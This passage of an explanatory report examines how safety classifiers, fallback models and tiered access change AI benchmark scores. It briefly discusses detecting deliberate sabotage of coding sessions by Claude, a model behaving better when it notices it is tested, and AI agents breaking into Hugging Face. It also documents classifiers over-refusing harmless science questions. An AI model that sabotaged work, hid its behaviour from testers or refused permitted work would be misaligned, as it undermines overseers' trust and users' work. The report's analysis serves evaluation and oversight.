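| Ordinary error | None | Other models make similar mistakes, and clearer instructions help | Scattered mistakes with no common purpose |

The experiment would need about 200 sessions under each description to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 90% to 80%, at the 5% significance level, and about 680 to detect a fall to 85%. The sessions should cover many tasks, since the gap in Du's study shrank when more designs were added. If Claude sabotaged only 1% of sessions, average scores would barely change, and testers would have to read the records of about 300 sessions to have a 95% chance of including a sabotaged one.

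A capable model might also notice that it was being tested and behave better than usual. Testing on real projects would reduce that problem, and Anthropic could already examine some of these projects if the accusers sent their session IDs. Others could check Anthropic's conclusions only if the accusers published the same session records, with private data removed.

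## Different versions for vetted customers and for testers

Anthropic and OpenAI both relax their cybersecurity restrictions for vetted customers, and when Fable launched, Anthropic planned to relax restrictions for some biologists too. Some testers also get versions that nobody can buy. A published score may therefore come from a model that most customers never use.

### Who gets Claude Mythos 5

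Claude Mythos 5 is the less restricted version of Fable 5 and costs the same, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. It went first to members of Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026 for organisations that defend critical software. They had been using the earlier Claude Mythos Preview and could upgrade on launch day. Anthropic lifts the cybersecurity classifiers for them. Anthropic adds partners periodically, in consultation with the US government. In June it was still planning a programme that would let security organisations apply "in a more systematic manner".

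The planned biology programme would give a small number of researchers at life-science organisations the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards, but with its cybersecurity safeguards still on. Anthropic's launch post calls this version Fable 5 in one paragraph and Mythos 5 in another, so readers can't tell from the name "Mythos 5" which filters are off.

For security work that Fable blocks, Anthropic recommends Claude Opus 4.8, with access through its Cyber Verification Program. How much a defender loses by using Opus depends on the task. In one of Anthropic's tests, models had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts and Opus 4.8 in about 22. The gap was much smaller on CyberGym, where models reproduce known vulnerabilities from a description. Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 78.1%.

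### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI calls its Trusted Access for Cyber programme Daybreak, and since August 2026 it has had two tiers. Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches. Red is for work that looks more like an attack, such as testing a client's defences by breaking in. The programme reduces refusals on some general models, and Red also gives access to models trained specifically for cybersecurity. OpenAI sets out which restrictions each tier changes:

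| | Public | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | No application needed | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only |
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Access |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Access with separate approval |

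An individual who wants Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan and register a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. They then go through an identity check, and OpenAI may still refuse access. Organisations describe their security work and the systems they plan to use. After approval, they have to switch the programme on for particular staff or projects, and they can't use it to serve their own customers without joining a separate partner programme.

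The strictest conditions apply to GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced the model on 5 November 2026 for finding vulnerabilities and developing fixes. OpenAI rates it "Critical" for cybersecurity, a step above the "High" rating of GPT-5.6 Cyber. Approved organisations can make API calls to it only from internet addresses they have registered.

When OpenAI launched the tiers, the Blue version answered barely more advanced security requests than the public model. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), the public GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of requests tied to advanced security work, such as chaining several flaws into one attack. The Blue version answered 2%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95%. Axios describes the Blue version as Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails. If so, most of these refusals came from the model's training rather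 than a filter around it, which would explain why OpenAI trained a separate model for Red instead of only switching filters off. Because GPT-5.6-Cyber and the public Sol have different weights, a score for GPT-5.6-Cyber is weaker evidence about Sol than a Mythos score is about Fable.

OpenAI also has a tier below the public one. For accounts OpenAI considers higher risk, GPT-6 Astra refuses a broader range of security requests, using an adjustable boundary that OpenAI trained into the model. Customers at three levels of trust can therefore send GPT-6 Astra the same question and get different answers, all correctly labelled with the same model name.

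These tiers can also affect a benchmark score by accident. An API request can include a field that specifies an access programme. If an approved project omits the field, it gets the highest tier available to it on earlier models, but the standard safeguards on models starting with GPT-6.1 Terra. A researcher at an approved security company could therefore run a benchmark on an older model without setting the field and publish a score that an ordinary customer can't reproduce.

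### The arguments over tiered access

OpenAI argues that trusted defenders should have the strongest tools "before attackers deploy offensive AI capabilities at scale". People without access can benefit too. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports that OpenAI used the model to find a serious flaw in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Google fixed the flaw, which protected Chrome users who had no access to the model.

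Vetting also makes misuse harder, since an attacker must pass an identity check and work from an account tied to a name. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that the checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". Vetting also gives no protection if someone steals the weights. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt would have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, but doesn't believe such states are prioritising this.

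The restrictions protect the public most where the restricted model is much better than its substitute, as in the Firefox test, and less on tasks like those in CyberGym, where Opus 4.8 is nearly as good.

Tiered access mainly disadvantages small organisations and individuals. A freelance security researcher who buys the hardware key, passes the identity check and joins Blue still gets standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI lets companies such as IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike build its security models into their own products. A start-up that competes with CrowdStrike needs OpenAI's permission to use the same models, and OpenAI says that no contract or purchase guarantees access. One of OpenAI's criteria is an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which a large company will usually find easier to meet.

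Vetting customers gives the provider a lot of power over who can do security research, but it doesn't prevent the provider's own mistakes. Axios noted that when OpenAI expanded Daybreak in August, it was still investigating how its own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

In biology, the same evidence supports both restricting a model and giving scientists access to it. Anthropic paired six biologists with people experienced in using language models and asked each pair to design a way to protect rice from an engineered fungus. With Mythos 5, the pairs finished in 16 hours. Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic had no comparison group working without AI to check that estimate, but even a much smaller saving would matter to a plant scientist waiting for approval. Two of the three pairs with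 a general biologist also beat all three pairs with a specialist. Anthropic considered the exercise its strongest single piece of evidence that the model might replace the rare expertise needed to develop new biological weapons.

### Which version Anthropic tested

Anthropic's system card for the two models says which version produced each result. In the card, "Mythos 5" means the model without safeguards, and "Fable 5" means the public model, with flagged work going to Opus 4.8. Only a few tests have scores for both versions.

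| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (repairing real software) | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 64.5% | Not reported | 57.9% |
| ExploitBench (attacking Chrome's code engine) | 78% | Not reported | 40% |
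| FrontierCode, hardest tasks | Not reported | 29.3% | 13.4% |

The classifiers made almost no difference on SWE-bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, 93 of Fable's 445 trials (20.9%) triggered a safeguard, and Opus 4.8 finished them. As a result, Fable's score was closer to Opus's than to Mythos's. Terminal-Bench isn't a hacking test, so programmers doing ordinary command-line work could see the same effect.

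The difference is most extreme on ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in Chrome's code engine and counts how many of 16 steps towards a full attack the model completes. Mythos 5 averaged 10.75 steps when the software prompted it to keep trying. Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56. Fable has no score because its safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, on average after 27 of a possible 300 turns.

Anthropic published no cybersecurity scores for Fable in the system card, reasoning that the classifiers fire so consistently that Fable's performance must be nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8. That inference is sensible for app users, because Opus takes over when the classifiers fire. But an API customer who hasn't set up a fallback gets a refusal, and would do worse than a customer who had chosen Opus. In the launch post, Anthropic reported that Fable made no progress on cyber tests with the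 fallback off.

Safeguards can also prevent a model from being scored on a test that sounds harmless. In ProgramBench, a model must rebuild a program using only its compiled version and documentation. Mythos 5 passed between 84% and 93% of the hidden checks, depending on how many sessions it had. Anthropic gave no result for Fable because Fable's cyber classifiers block this kind of work.

The summary table's scores for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on a benchmark of legal work can't be compared, because the two models answered different questions. Mythos scored 16.9% on the public questions, and Fable scored 13.3% on a separate set that the benchmark's makers keep private. The gap therefore isn't evidence of another effect of the safeguards.

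Some of the biology results come from a third version. For its expert red-teaming and several tests on known biological weapons, Anthropic used an earlier "helpful-only" model, which lacked the training that makes Claude refuse harmful requests. Anthropic expected this model and the final Mythos 5 to have similar dangerous abilities, but did not compare them directly.

A Mythos score is good evidence of what the weights can do. For the public product, it is best read as an upper estimate, close where classifiers rarely trigger and far too high where they often do. Humanity's Last Exam includes biology and chemistry questions, so Fable would probably have scored below 64.5% on it. The figures for other companies' models in the comparison columns mostly come from those companies or from public leaderboards, so a reader may be comparing Anthropic's restricted version with a competitor's public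 one.

### Testing with the safeguards off

Outside testers often test versions that differ from the released product. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested early checkpoints of Mythos 5, which are copies saved before training finished. One completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network in six of ten attempts. Artificial Analysis (2026) had access to Fable 5 before its release, but tested it with the fallback to Opus 4.8 turned on, a setup much closer to what app users get.

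The clearest recent example of testing without safeguards is AISI's work on OpenAI's models. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in, unlike earlier test networks, which contained a weak path for models to find. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, built it with the security company SpecterOps, and had Britain's National Cyber Security Centre review the design.

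The results appear in Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*:

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 runs that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Never solved | | |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks.

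Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence of a high success rate, because a true rate below 78% would produce that result less than 5% of the time. However, a configuration mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, which made the test somewhat easier. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before its release, so the version OpenAI released may differ.

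*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the summary of AISI's technical report, states that the results don't reflect how the models perform in public use, where safeguards are on. AISI turned the safeguards off for all three models, so the comparison is fair. GPT-5.6 Sol failed because it was less capable at this task, not because a filter stopped it.

Testing without the safeguards is the right way to find out how dangerous the model would be if somebody stole the weights or got past the filters. A test with the safeguards on would have measured how well the filters work. The result supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating, but it doesn't show that a subscriber could break into a company for $168. Even an organisation in Daybreak Red doesn't get the access AISI had, since OpenAI says some safeguards can still apply there.

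### ARC Prize and the private questions

Anthropic's data policy was the obstacle for one tester. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' services. It wanted the data to detect attacks spread over many requests and to find false alarms. Anthropic promised not to train new Claude models on the data, to log every time a person looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

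The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and keeps some of them secret so that scores reflect a model's ability to solve unfamiliar problems and not its memory of training examples. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because the policy would have exposed the private questions. It offered to publish results if it could test the model without handing over those questions.

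A leak can inflate a score considerably. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a test's 100 private questions. If 20 of them leak into its training data and it memorises the answers, it will get those 20 right and 48 of the other 80, for a score of 68%. Nobody could tell from the score that eight points came from memory. The foundation would also have to write new questions, because the old ones would no longer be reliable for any model trained on the leaked data.

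Anthropic promised not to train on the data, which addresses the most obvious danger, but ARC Prize could not check this, and a stored copy can leak by accident. Anthropic also had a sound safety reason for keeping the data. As a result, customers had no independently verified score on these puzzles for a model that Anthropic was advertising as the best in the world on nearly every benchmark it had tested.

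The refusal did not last, and ARC Prize's *Results* now lists Fable 5 at 98.5% on the first version of the puzzles and 89.2% on the second. The entry is dated 9 June, the model's release date, and gives no explanation of how the foundation and Anthropic settled the question of data retention. Fable 5 has no score on the third version, although Fable 5.2 scored 97.72%. The missing score may be unrelated to data retention, since several models from other companies also lack one.

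### Special versions on leaderboards

The best-known case of a developer submitting a special version to a leaderboard came from Meta in April 2025. When Meta released its Llama 4 models, it advertised a score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, which put it in second place. LMArena is a website where people compare two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the one they prefer. The model on the leaderboard was an "experimental chat version" that Meta had optimised for conversation, and it was different from the one developers could download. Meta mentioned this in its announcement, but in small print that many readers missed.

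After complaints, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons so people could see what voters had liked. Many of the model's answers were long, chatty and full of emoji. LMArena also tested the version Meta had released, which placed around 32nd. It said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was customised, and changed its own policies to put more weight on fair and reproducible results.

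Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went beyond one model. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on LMArena before releasing Llama 4, and that companies could choose which results to publish. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta, but an experiment they ran supports their concern. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names and got scores 17 points apart.

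A company can benefit from differences like that by submitting many versions. Suppose 27 variants are equally good, and chance shifts their scores with a standard deviation of about 10 points. The highest-scoring one will on average land about 20 points above its true level, and a company that publishes only that score will appear to have made progress.

The study urged LMArena to publish the results of every private variant, limit how many each company could test, and show models to voters more evenly. LMArena disputed some of the findings. It refused to publish scores for unreleased models, saying the public couldn't try them, but was open to changing how it chose which models to show.

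Private testing is harmless if it only helps a company decide what to release and the leaderboard then collects new votes on the released model, because those votes gradually reduce the effect of luck on its score. With Llama 4 Maverick, more votes on the original entry would only have given a more precise score for a model that nobody could download.

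## How refusals and fallbacks change a benchmark score

Outside testers of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 used the same product as everyone else, unlike the people who voted on Llama 4 Maverick. But Fable 5's safety classifiers repeatedly flagged their questions, and the testers then got either an answer from Claude Opus 4.8 or a refusal. They had to decide how to score flagged tasks, and on one science test that decision determined whether Fable 5 ranked second or 94th.

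### Four scores from one set of tasks

Let *f* be the share of tasks that the classifiers flag, *a* the tested model's accuracy on the unflagged tasks, and *b* the fallback model's accuracy on the flagged ones. Let *c* be the accuracy the tested model would have had on the flagged tasks with its classifiers off. A tester with good logs can measure *f*, *a* and *b*, but nobody can measure *c* with access to only the public model.

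Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 tasks and the classifiers flag 100 of them, so *f* is 10%. The tested model solves 720 of the other 900 (*a* = 80%). The fallback model solves 50 of the flagged tasks (*b* = 50%), and the tested model would have solved 70 of them (*c* = 70%).

| Score | Formula | Result | Whose experience it matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| With fallback | (1 − *f*)*a* + *fb* | 77% | An app user |
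| With refusals as failures | (1 − *f*)*a* | 72% | An API customer with no fallback |
| On unflagged tasks | *a* | 80% | Someone whose work never sets off a classifier |
| Full capability | (1 − *f*)*a* + *fc* | 79% | A vetted customer with the classifiers off |

A rival model that scores 78% on the same 1,000 tasks beats the scores of 77% and 72% but loses to those of 80% and 79%, so either company could honestly claim to have the better model.

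The score with fallback is below full capability by *f*(*c* − *b*), which is 2 points here. Counting refusals as failures lowers the score by *fc*, or 7 points. The score on unflagged tasks is off by *f*(*a* − *c*), which makes it 1 point too high in this example because the model does worse on the flagged tasks than on the rest. It would be too low if the classifiers flagged the model's best subject. If the fallback model is nearly as good as the tested one, the score with fallback stays close to full capability even when the classifiers flag a large share of the test.

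Comparing a model with its own fallback is simpler. The fallback model answers the flagged tasks in both cases, so those tasks cancel out. If the fallback model running alone has an accuracy of *b′* on the unflagged tasks, the tested model leads by (1 − *f*)(*a* − *b′*). Chance aside, the tested model can score lower than its fallback only by doing worse on the tasks it answers itself. In *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*, The Decoder reported that Fable with fallback came first on all eight of Artificial Analysis' subject indices, including healthcare, and that its fallback, Opus 4.8, came second.

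### What the June scores imply

Artificial Analysis gave Fable 64.9 on its Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests, and ranked it first. Opus 4.8 was 3.5 points behind and GPT-5.5 about 5. The classifiers had sent about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions, to Opus, and Fable's score includes Opus's answers.

If Opus did as well on those tasks as it did on the whole index, where it scored about 61, its answers contributed roughly 5 of Fable's 64.9 points. If refusals had counted as failures, Fable would then have scored about 60, slightly behind Opus and level with GPT-5.5. Fable's first place therefore probably depended on the fallback, though this estimate is rough because the index weights its tests unequally and some of them don't produce a percentage of correct answers.

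Fable scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, with 9% of questions falling back to Opus. Opus's answers could have supplied between 0 and 9 of those 53 points, so Fable's own answers supplied between 44 and 53. Fable could have earned between 0 and 9 points on the questions that fell back, so it would have scored between 44% and 62% if it had answered every question itself.

Both ends of that range are implausible. Fable's full capability would be 44% only if Opus answered every flagged question correctly and Fable would have missed them all, and 62% only if the reverse were true. If Fable would have beaten Opus by 20 percentage points on the flagged questions, its full capability was about 55%. Fable's lead over Opus is also more certain than the range suggests. It was just over 7 points on the whole test, which means about 8 on the questions Fable answered itself.

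The choice of rule mattered far more on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that the API refused many questions, especially on biology and cybersecurity, so the company ran the model with Opus 4.8 as a fallback. With the fallback, Fable scored 93.18% and ranked second. When refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56% and ranked 94th, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*.

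From these two numbers, we can estimate that Fable refused between 37.6% and 44.4% of the questions. The lower bound is the gap between the two scores, which consists of questions that Fable refused and Opus got right. The upper bound is everything except the 55.6% that Fable answered correctly itself. Fable was right on at least 89% of the questions it did answer. Opus supplied about two in five of the correct answers in the 93.18% score.

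The 55.56% score is realistic for an API customer who asks this kind of question and has no fallback. It is a nearly useless measure of how much science Fable knows, because most of the lost points come from refusals. The higher score is probably close to Fable's full capability, since the best models have little room left to improve on this test. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi lists Anthropic's own result as 94% and notes that the company considers the test saturated.

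Vals AI's overall index, which covers economically useful work, was only 0.22 points higher with fallback (75.14%) than with refusals counted as failures (74.92%). Opus 4.8 scored about 70% on the index, so this difference suggests that the classifiers flagged only about 0.3% of the index's tasks. A customer who looked only at the index would not know that Fable refused more than a third of a science test.

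ProgramBench, in which models rebuild a program from its compiled version, is the extreme case, with a fallback rate of 100% according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Fable's score with fallback would therefore be Opus 4.8's score, which thezvi gives as 79% to 88%. Its score would be zero if refusals counted as failures, and excluding flagged tasks would leave nothing to score. Mythos 5 scored 84% to 93%, so Fable's classifiers lower the score on this test by about 5 points for an app user and to zero for an API customer without a fallback.

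### Tasks that change hands halfway

The formulas assume that one model or the other does the whole of each task. That works for exam questions, but an agent may spend an hour on a task before a classifier interrupts it.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han et al., 2026) tested agents on long professional projects contributed by more than 250 industry experts. The agents had to produce files such as financial workbooks, 3D models or instructions for a milling machine, and passed a task only if they earned full credit. The researchers ran Fable in Claude Code, which can hand a flagged task to Opus 4.8 midway. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the answer, so the researchers had to search the logs for it.

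Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks diverted to Opus and 22.0% on both groups combined. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the evaluators also reported that Fable refused about 35% of the tasks.

These figures are inconsistent. If every task belongs to one group or the other, then 22.8(1 − *f*) + 17.6*f* = 22.0, which makes *f* about 15%, or between 13% and 17% allowing for rounding. If 35% of the tasks had fallen back to Opus, the combined rate would have been 21.0%. The main results table in *Agents' Last Exam* confirms the 22.0% but doesn't break it down by which model did the work. Perhaps the 35% came from a different set of tasks or runs, or flags were counted differently.

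If diverted tasks count as failures, the discrepancy changes Fable's pass rate, which would be about 19% with the smaller share and 15% with the larger. The test used 152 public tasks, so Opus took over about 23 of them with the smaller share and 53 with the larger. The 17.6% therefore represents only about four successes with the smaller share, or about nine with the larger.

The 17.6% measures how well Opus finishes work that Fable began, without access to Fable's reasoning, so it isn't a score for Opus either. Opus might do better than it would alone because part of the work is already done, or worse because it misunderstands what Fable was trying to do. Working alone in Claude Code, Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% of all the tasks. That is slightly lower, but the two figures cover different sets of tasks, so they don't show that the handover helped.

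GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex beat Fable under both rules, by 24.0% to 22.0% on all tasks and by 23.8% to 22.8% when the evaluators left out the diverted tasks. With so few tasks, chance could easily produce either gap. GPT-5.5's pass rate also depended on the software around the model, ranging from 19.1% to 24.0% across the five programs that Sun and colleagues tried.

### Flagged tasks are not a random sample

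The score on unflagged tasks counts only answers from the tested model, so it seems the purest of the four. But it represents the whole benchmark only if the flagged tasks resemble the others, and they usually don't.

The biology software company LatchBio ran Fable 5.1 on its benchmarks when the model came out in September 2026, and recorded 10,552 attempts. Fable 5.1 almost always refused tasks about pathogens, such as how viruses escape the immune system. It also refused some tasks with less obvious risks, such as interpreting how a person's genetic variants affect their response to a drug. It never refused tasks on model organisms such as zebrafish and mice, and it seldom refused to write routine data-processing code. A score based only on the tasks it answered would therefore cover a narrower and possibly easier range of biology.

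On one of the benchmarks, Fable 5.1 answered 7 of 100 tasks. Even seven correct answers would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 65%. LatchBio saw better reasoning from Fable 5.1 than from Opus 5 on several tasks, including one where Fable 5.1 detected that a tool's default filter would give the wrong count. But LatchBio concluded that it was difficult to compare the two models' scores fairly, because Fable 5.1 had attempted fewer tasks and the tasks differed in difficulty.

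A tester can partly fix this by scoring every model on the same subset of tasks. Suppose the rival in the invented example, with 78% overall, solves 82% of the 900 unflagged tasks and 42% of the 100 flagged ones. On the 900 tasks that both models answered, the rival leads by 82% to 80%. Comparing the first model's 80% with the rival's 78% would rank them in the wrong order, because only the rival's score includes the hardest tasks. The correction takes little work, since the rival has already answered all 1,000 tasks and the tester only has to recount.

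Even then, the test includes only questions that one company's classifiers did not block. A biology benchmark without virology can show which model is better at the remaining biology, but not which one a virologist should use. If several companies' models refuse different questions, the set that all of them answer is even smaller.

Leaderboards can also unintentionally favor companies that provide a fallback. Artificial Analysis ran Fable with Opus as a fallback, so Fable could still earn points for Opus's answer when a question was flagged. A rival that blocks a question and has no fallback may get nothing for it. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* says that questions blocked by a proprietary model's APIs "may lower scores", but considers the effect immaterial. Counting the fallback's answers is reasonable in a comparison of products, since the fallback is part of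 what Anthropic sells, but less reasonable in a comparison of models.

### Why benchmarks set off more flags than ordinary use

Anthropic reported fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Most tests with published figures had higher rates, but a few had lower ones. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5* (2026) recorded fallbacks on only 2% of the tasks in GDPval-AA, its test of office work. Endor Labs, a software security company, gave Fable 200 security-related coding tasks and saw no safety refusals. But when a tester publishing as seconds0 gave Fable 120 harmless multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, the classifier blocked 43, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

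| Test of Fable 5 | What it covers | Flagged share |
|---|---|---|
| Endor Labs' coding tasks | Writing secure code | 0% |
| GDPval-AA | Office work | 2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long professional projects | 35% reported, about 15% implied |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, run by Anthropic | Command-line work | 20.9% |
| seconds0's questions | Academic subjects | 36% |
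| GPQA Diamond, run by Vals AI | Biology, chemistry and physics | 38% to 44% implied |
| ProgramBench | Rebuilding compiled programs | 100% |

A classifier can flag a much larger share of a benchmark than of ordinary traffic, mainly because their subject matter differs. Suppose it flags 90% of questions about biology and chemistry and 1% of everything else. It will flag 2.8% of ordinary traffic if 2% of those questions are about these sciences, and 36.6% of a benchmark if 40% of its questions are.

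Anthropic's figure also counts whole sessions, while each question on Humanity's Last Exam is a single request. Comparing 9% with 5% therefore probably understates how much more often the exam's questions triggered a flag.

A task's subject doesn't fully explain whether Fable will answer it. Fable answered all of Endor Labs' tasks and none of ProgramBench's, though both involve software that a security classifier might be expected to flag. Endor Labs tested whether models could write safe code, while ProgramBench requires work that resembles reverse engineering. Wording can also matter. In a small benchmark published by Ruby on Rails (2026), a project that makes software for building websites, Fable 5 failed all three attempts at a task written like a report from a hired hacker. Fable 5.1 fixed every problem in the same report.

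The classifier in seconds0's test blocked every high-school biology question but only 73% of virology questions. With so few questions per subject, the difference could be chance. But blocking all the high-school questions is hard to justify as a precaution against dangerous research.

The program that controls the model can also change the flagged share, *f*, even when the model and tasks are the same. On one of LatchBio's benchmarks, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a program called Pi and 16.8% in Claude Code. Outside the biosecurity tests, most of its refusals came after it had started work, typically after it had run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens. The classifiers were therefore probably reacting to material that appeared during the work, such as the contents of a data file, and different programs give the model different text.

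### Scores that go out of date

Anthropic can retune the classifiers without changing the model's name, so a score measured in June may no longer be accurate in July.

The best evidence comes from Mercor, a company that tests models on professional work. When Fable came out, Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reported that the model was far ahead of others on a software engineering benchmark. Mercor repeated the test after Fable returned on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the score had fallen by about 10 points to 54.8%. Fable was still first, but its lead over Opus 4.8 had shrunk to 9.5 points.

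| Mercor's test | June | July |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering: connecting systems | 61.33% | 59.33% |
| Software engineering: diagnosing faults from system logs | 69.67% | 50.33% |
| Professional services | 43.6% | 43.3% |

Mercor attributed the drop to the new classifier. This inference is convincing, although Mercor published no count of flagged tasks. Anthropic had warned that the classifier would flag more harmless debugging, and nearly all of the drop was in debugging, while the professional-services score stayed the same. If nothing else changed, the classifier must have affected at least 19% of the fault-diagnosis tasks, because each newly flagged task can reduce the number of successes by at most one. The real share was probably higher, since Opus would have solved some of the flagged tasks.

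Scores also change when testers revise their benchmarks. On 9 June, Fable 5 scored 64.9 on the Intelligence Index. A week later, Artificial Analysis released a new version of the index with some harder tests, and Fable 5's score fell to 60. Opus 4.8 fell from about 61 to 56, so the gap between the two models hardly changed. By 1 September, Artificial Analysis listed Fable 5 at 62.

Fable's score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 53% to 55.5% over the summer. During that time, Anthropic retuned two classifiers and Artificial Analysis replaced the model that grades the answers. Either change could have caused the rise, so the higher score isn't evidence that Fable improved or that its classifiers became less strict.

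A model's rank can fall even when its score stays the same. Vals AI still lists Fable 5 at 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, but it now ranks tenth out of 138 models. The score has a margin of error of almost 2 points, and many of the best models have similar scores.

A useful benchmark report therefore needs to name both the tested model and the fallback model, and to give the date of the run and the share of tasks the fallback answered. seconds0 warned that the measured refusal rates reflect one configuration on one day, not a permanent property of Fable. The same warning applies to any score that depends on those rates.

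### How testers handle later models

Testers have become more careful since June. For Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) used Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks. It reported scores with fallback alongside scores that counted fallback-assisted tasks as failures. For two of the benchmarks it also gave the number of flagged tasks, which is enough to work out the other scores.

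| | SRE Bench | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a fallback | 195 of 262 | 23 of 267 |
| Score with fallback | 22.9% | 85.0% |
| Score with refusals as failures | 10.7% | 79.0% |
| Score on unflagged tasks | 41.8% | 86.5% |
| Possible range of full capability | 10.7% to 85.1% | 79.0% to 87.6% |

On Terminal-Bench, all the scores are similarly high. On SRE Bench, which tests keeping online services running, the highest score is four times the lowest. Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the 67 tasks it finished without a fallback, while the runs that used a fallback solved 32 of 195. Fable 5.1 may be much better than the Opus models at this work, or the unflagged tasks may have been easier.

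A tester could find out by running Opus 5 alone on all 262 tasks. If Opus 5 also solved about 40% of the 67 unflagged tasks, those tasks were easier than the flagged ones. If it solved about 16% of them, Fable 5.1 would have a large advantage that barely shows in the combined score of 22.9%.

The fallback made a small difference even on legal work. Fable 5.1 scored 55.29% on Legal Research Bench with fallback and 54.33% without credit for fallback-assisted tasks. On another legal test, its score fell from 6.67% to 5.83% without that credit.

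Artificial Analysis now labels its entries for the model "Default Fallback", as in its *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5*. In September it reported that the fallback models had written about 4% of the output tokens across its index. This figure isn't directly comparable with Fable 5's 8% in June, which counted tasks. If the classifiers still flagged 8% of tasks, and the fallback models wrote half as much per flagged task as Fable wrote on each of the others, the fallback models' share of tokens would be about 4%.

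The scoring rule can still change which of two models with close scores ranks higher. When Anthropic released Opus 5 over the summer, it scored 61 on the index and Fable 5 with fallback scored 60, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Opus 5 does not fall back to another model on biology or chemistry questions, so it could answer many that Fable had to pass to Opus 4.8. If Fable would have scored 15 points higher than Opus 4.8 on 8% of the tasks, it would have scored about 1.2 points higher overall without fallback, enough to put it ahead of Opus 5. But customers could not use that extra ability, so the published order was the right one for anyone choosing between the two products.

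UK AISI's testing software, Inspect, can run a test with fallback models and log each handover. The tester can also count a refusal as an error, and by default an error stops the whole run. Some agent programs in Inspect retry a refused request three times by default, while others do not retry, and this can change the flagged share.

The fallback option works only on Anthropic's own API. On Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, Inspect shows a warning and ignores the setting. A tester who moves the same test to one of those clouds and misses the warning will get a score that counts refusals as failures instead of one that includes fallback answers. Once a fallback model has answered, Anthropic's API doesn't report why the first model declined, so testers can count how often this happens but can't sort the cases by subject.

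Inspect's fallback option also covers Fable 5.2, and testers face the same decisions as with Fable 5.1. But no outside tester appears to have published paired scores for Fable 5.2, as Vals AI did for Fable 5.1. Without those scores, or at least the share of prompts that were flagged, readers can't tell how much of a Fable 5.2 score comes from an Opus model's answers.

### When the tester can't count the flags

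All of these calculations require either *f* or two scores from which to estimate it. A tester would have had neither under the hidden safeguard that Anthropic briefly applied to AI development in June.

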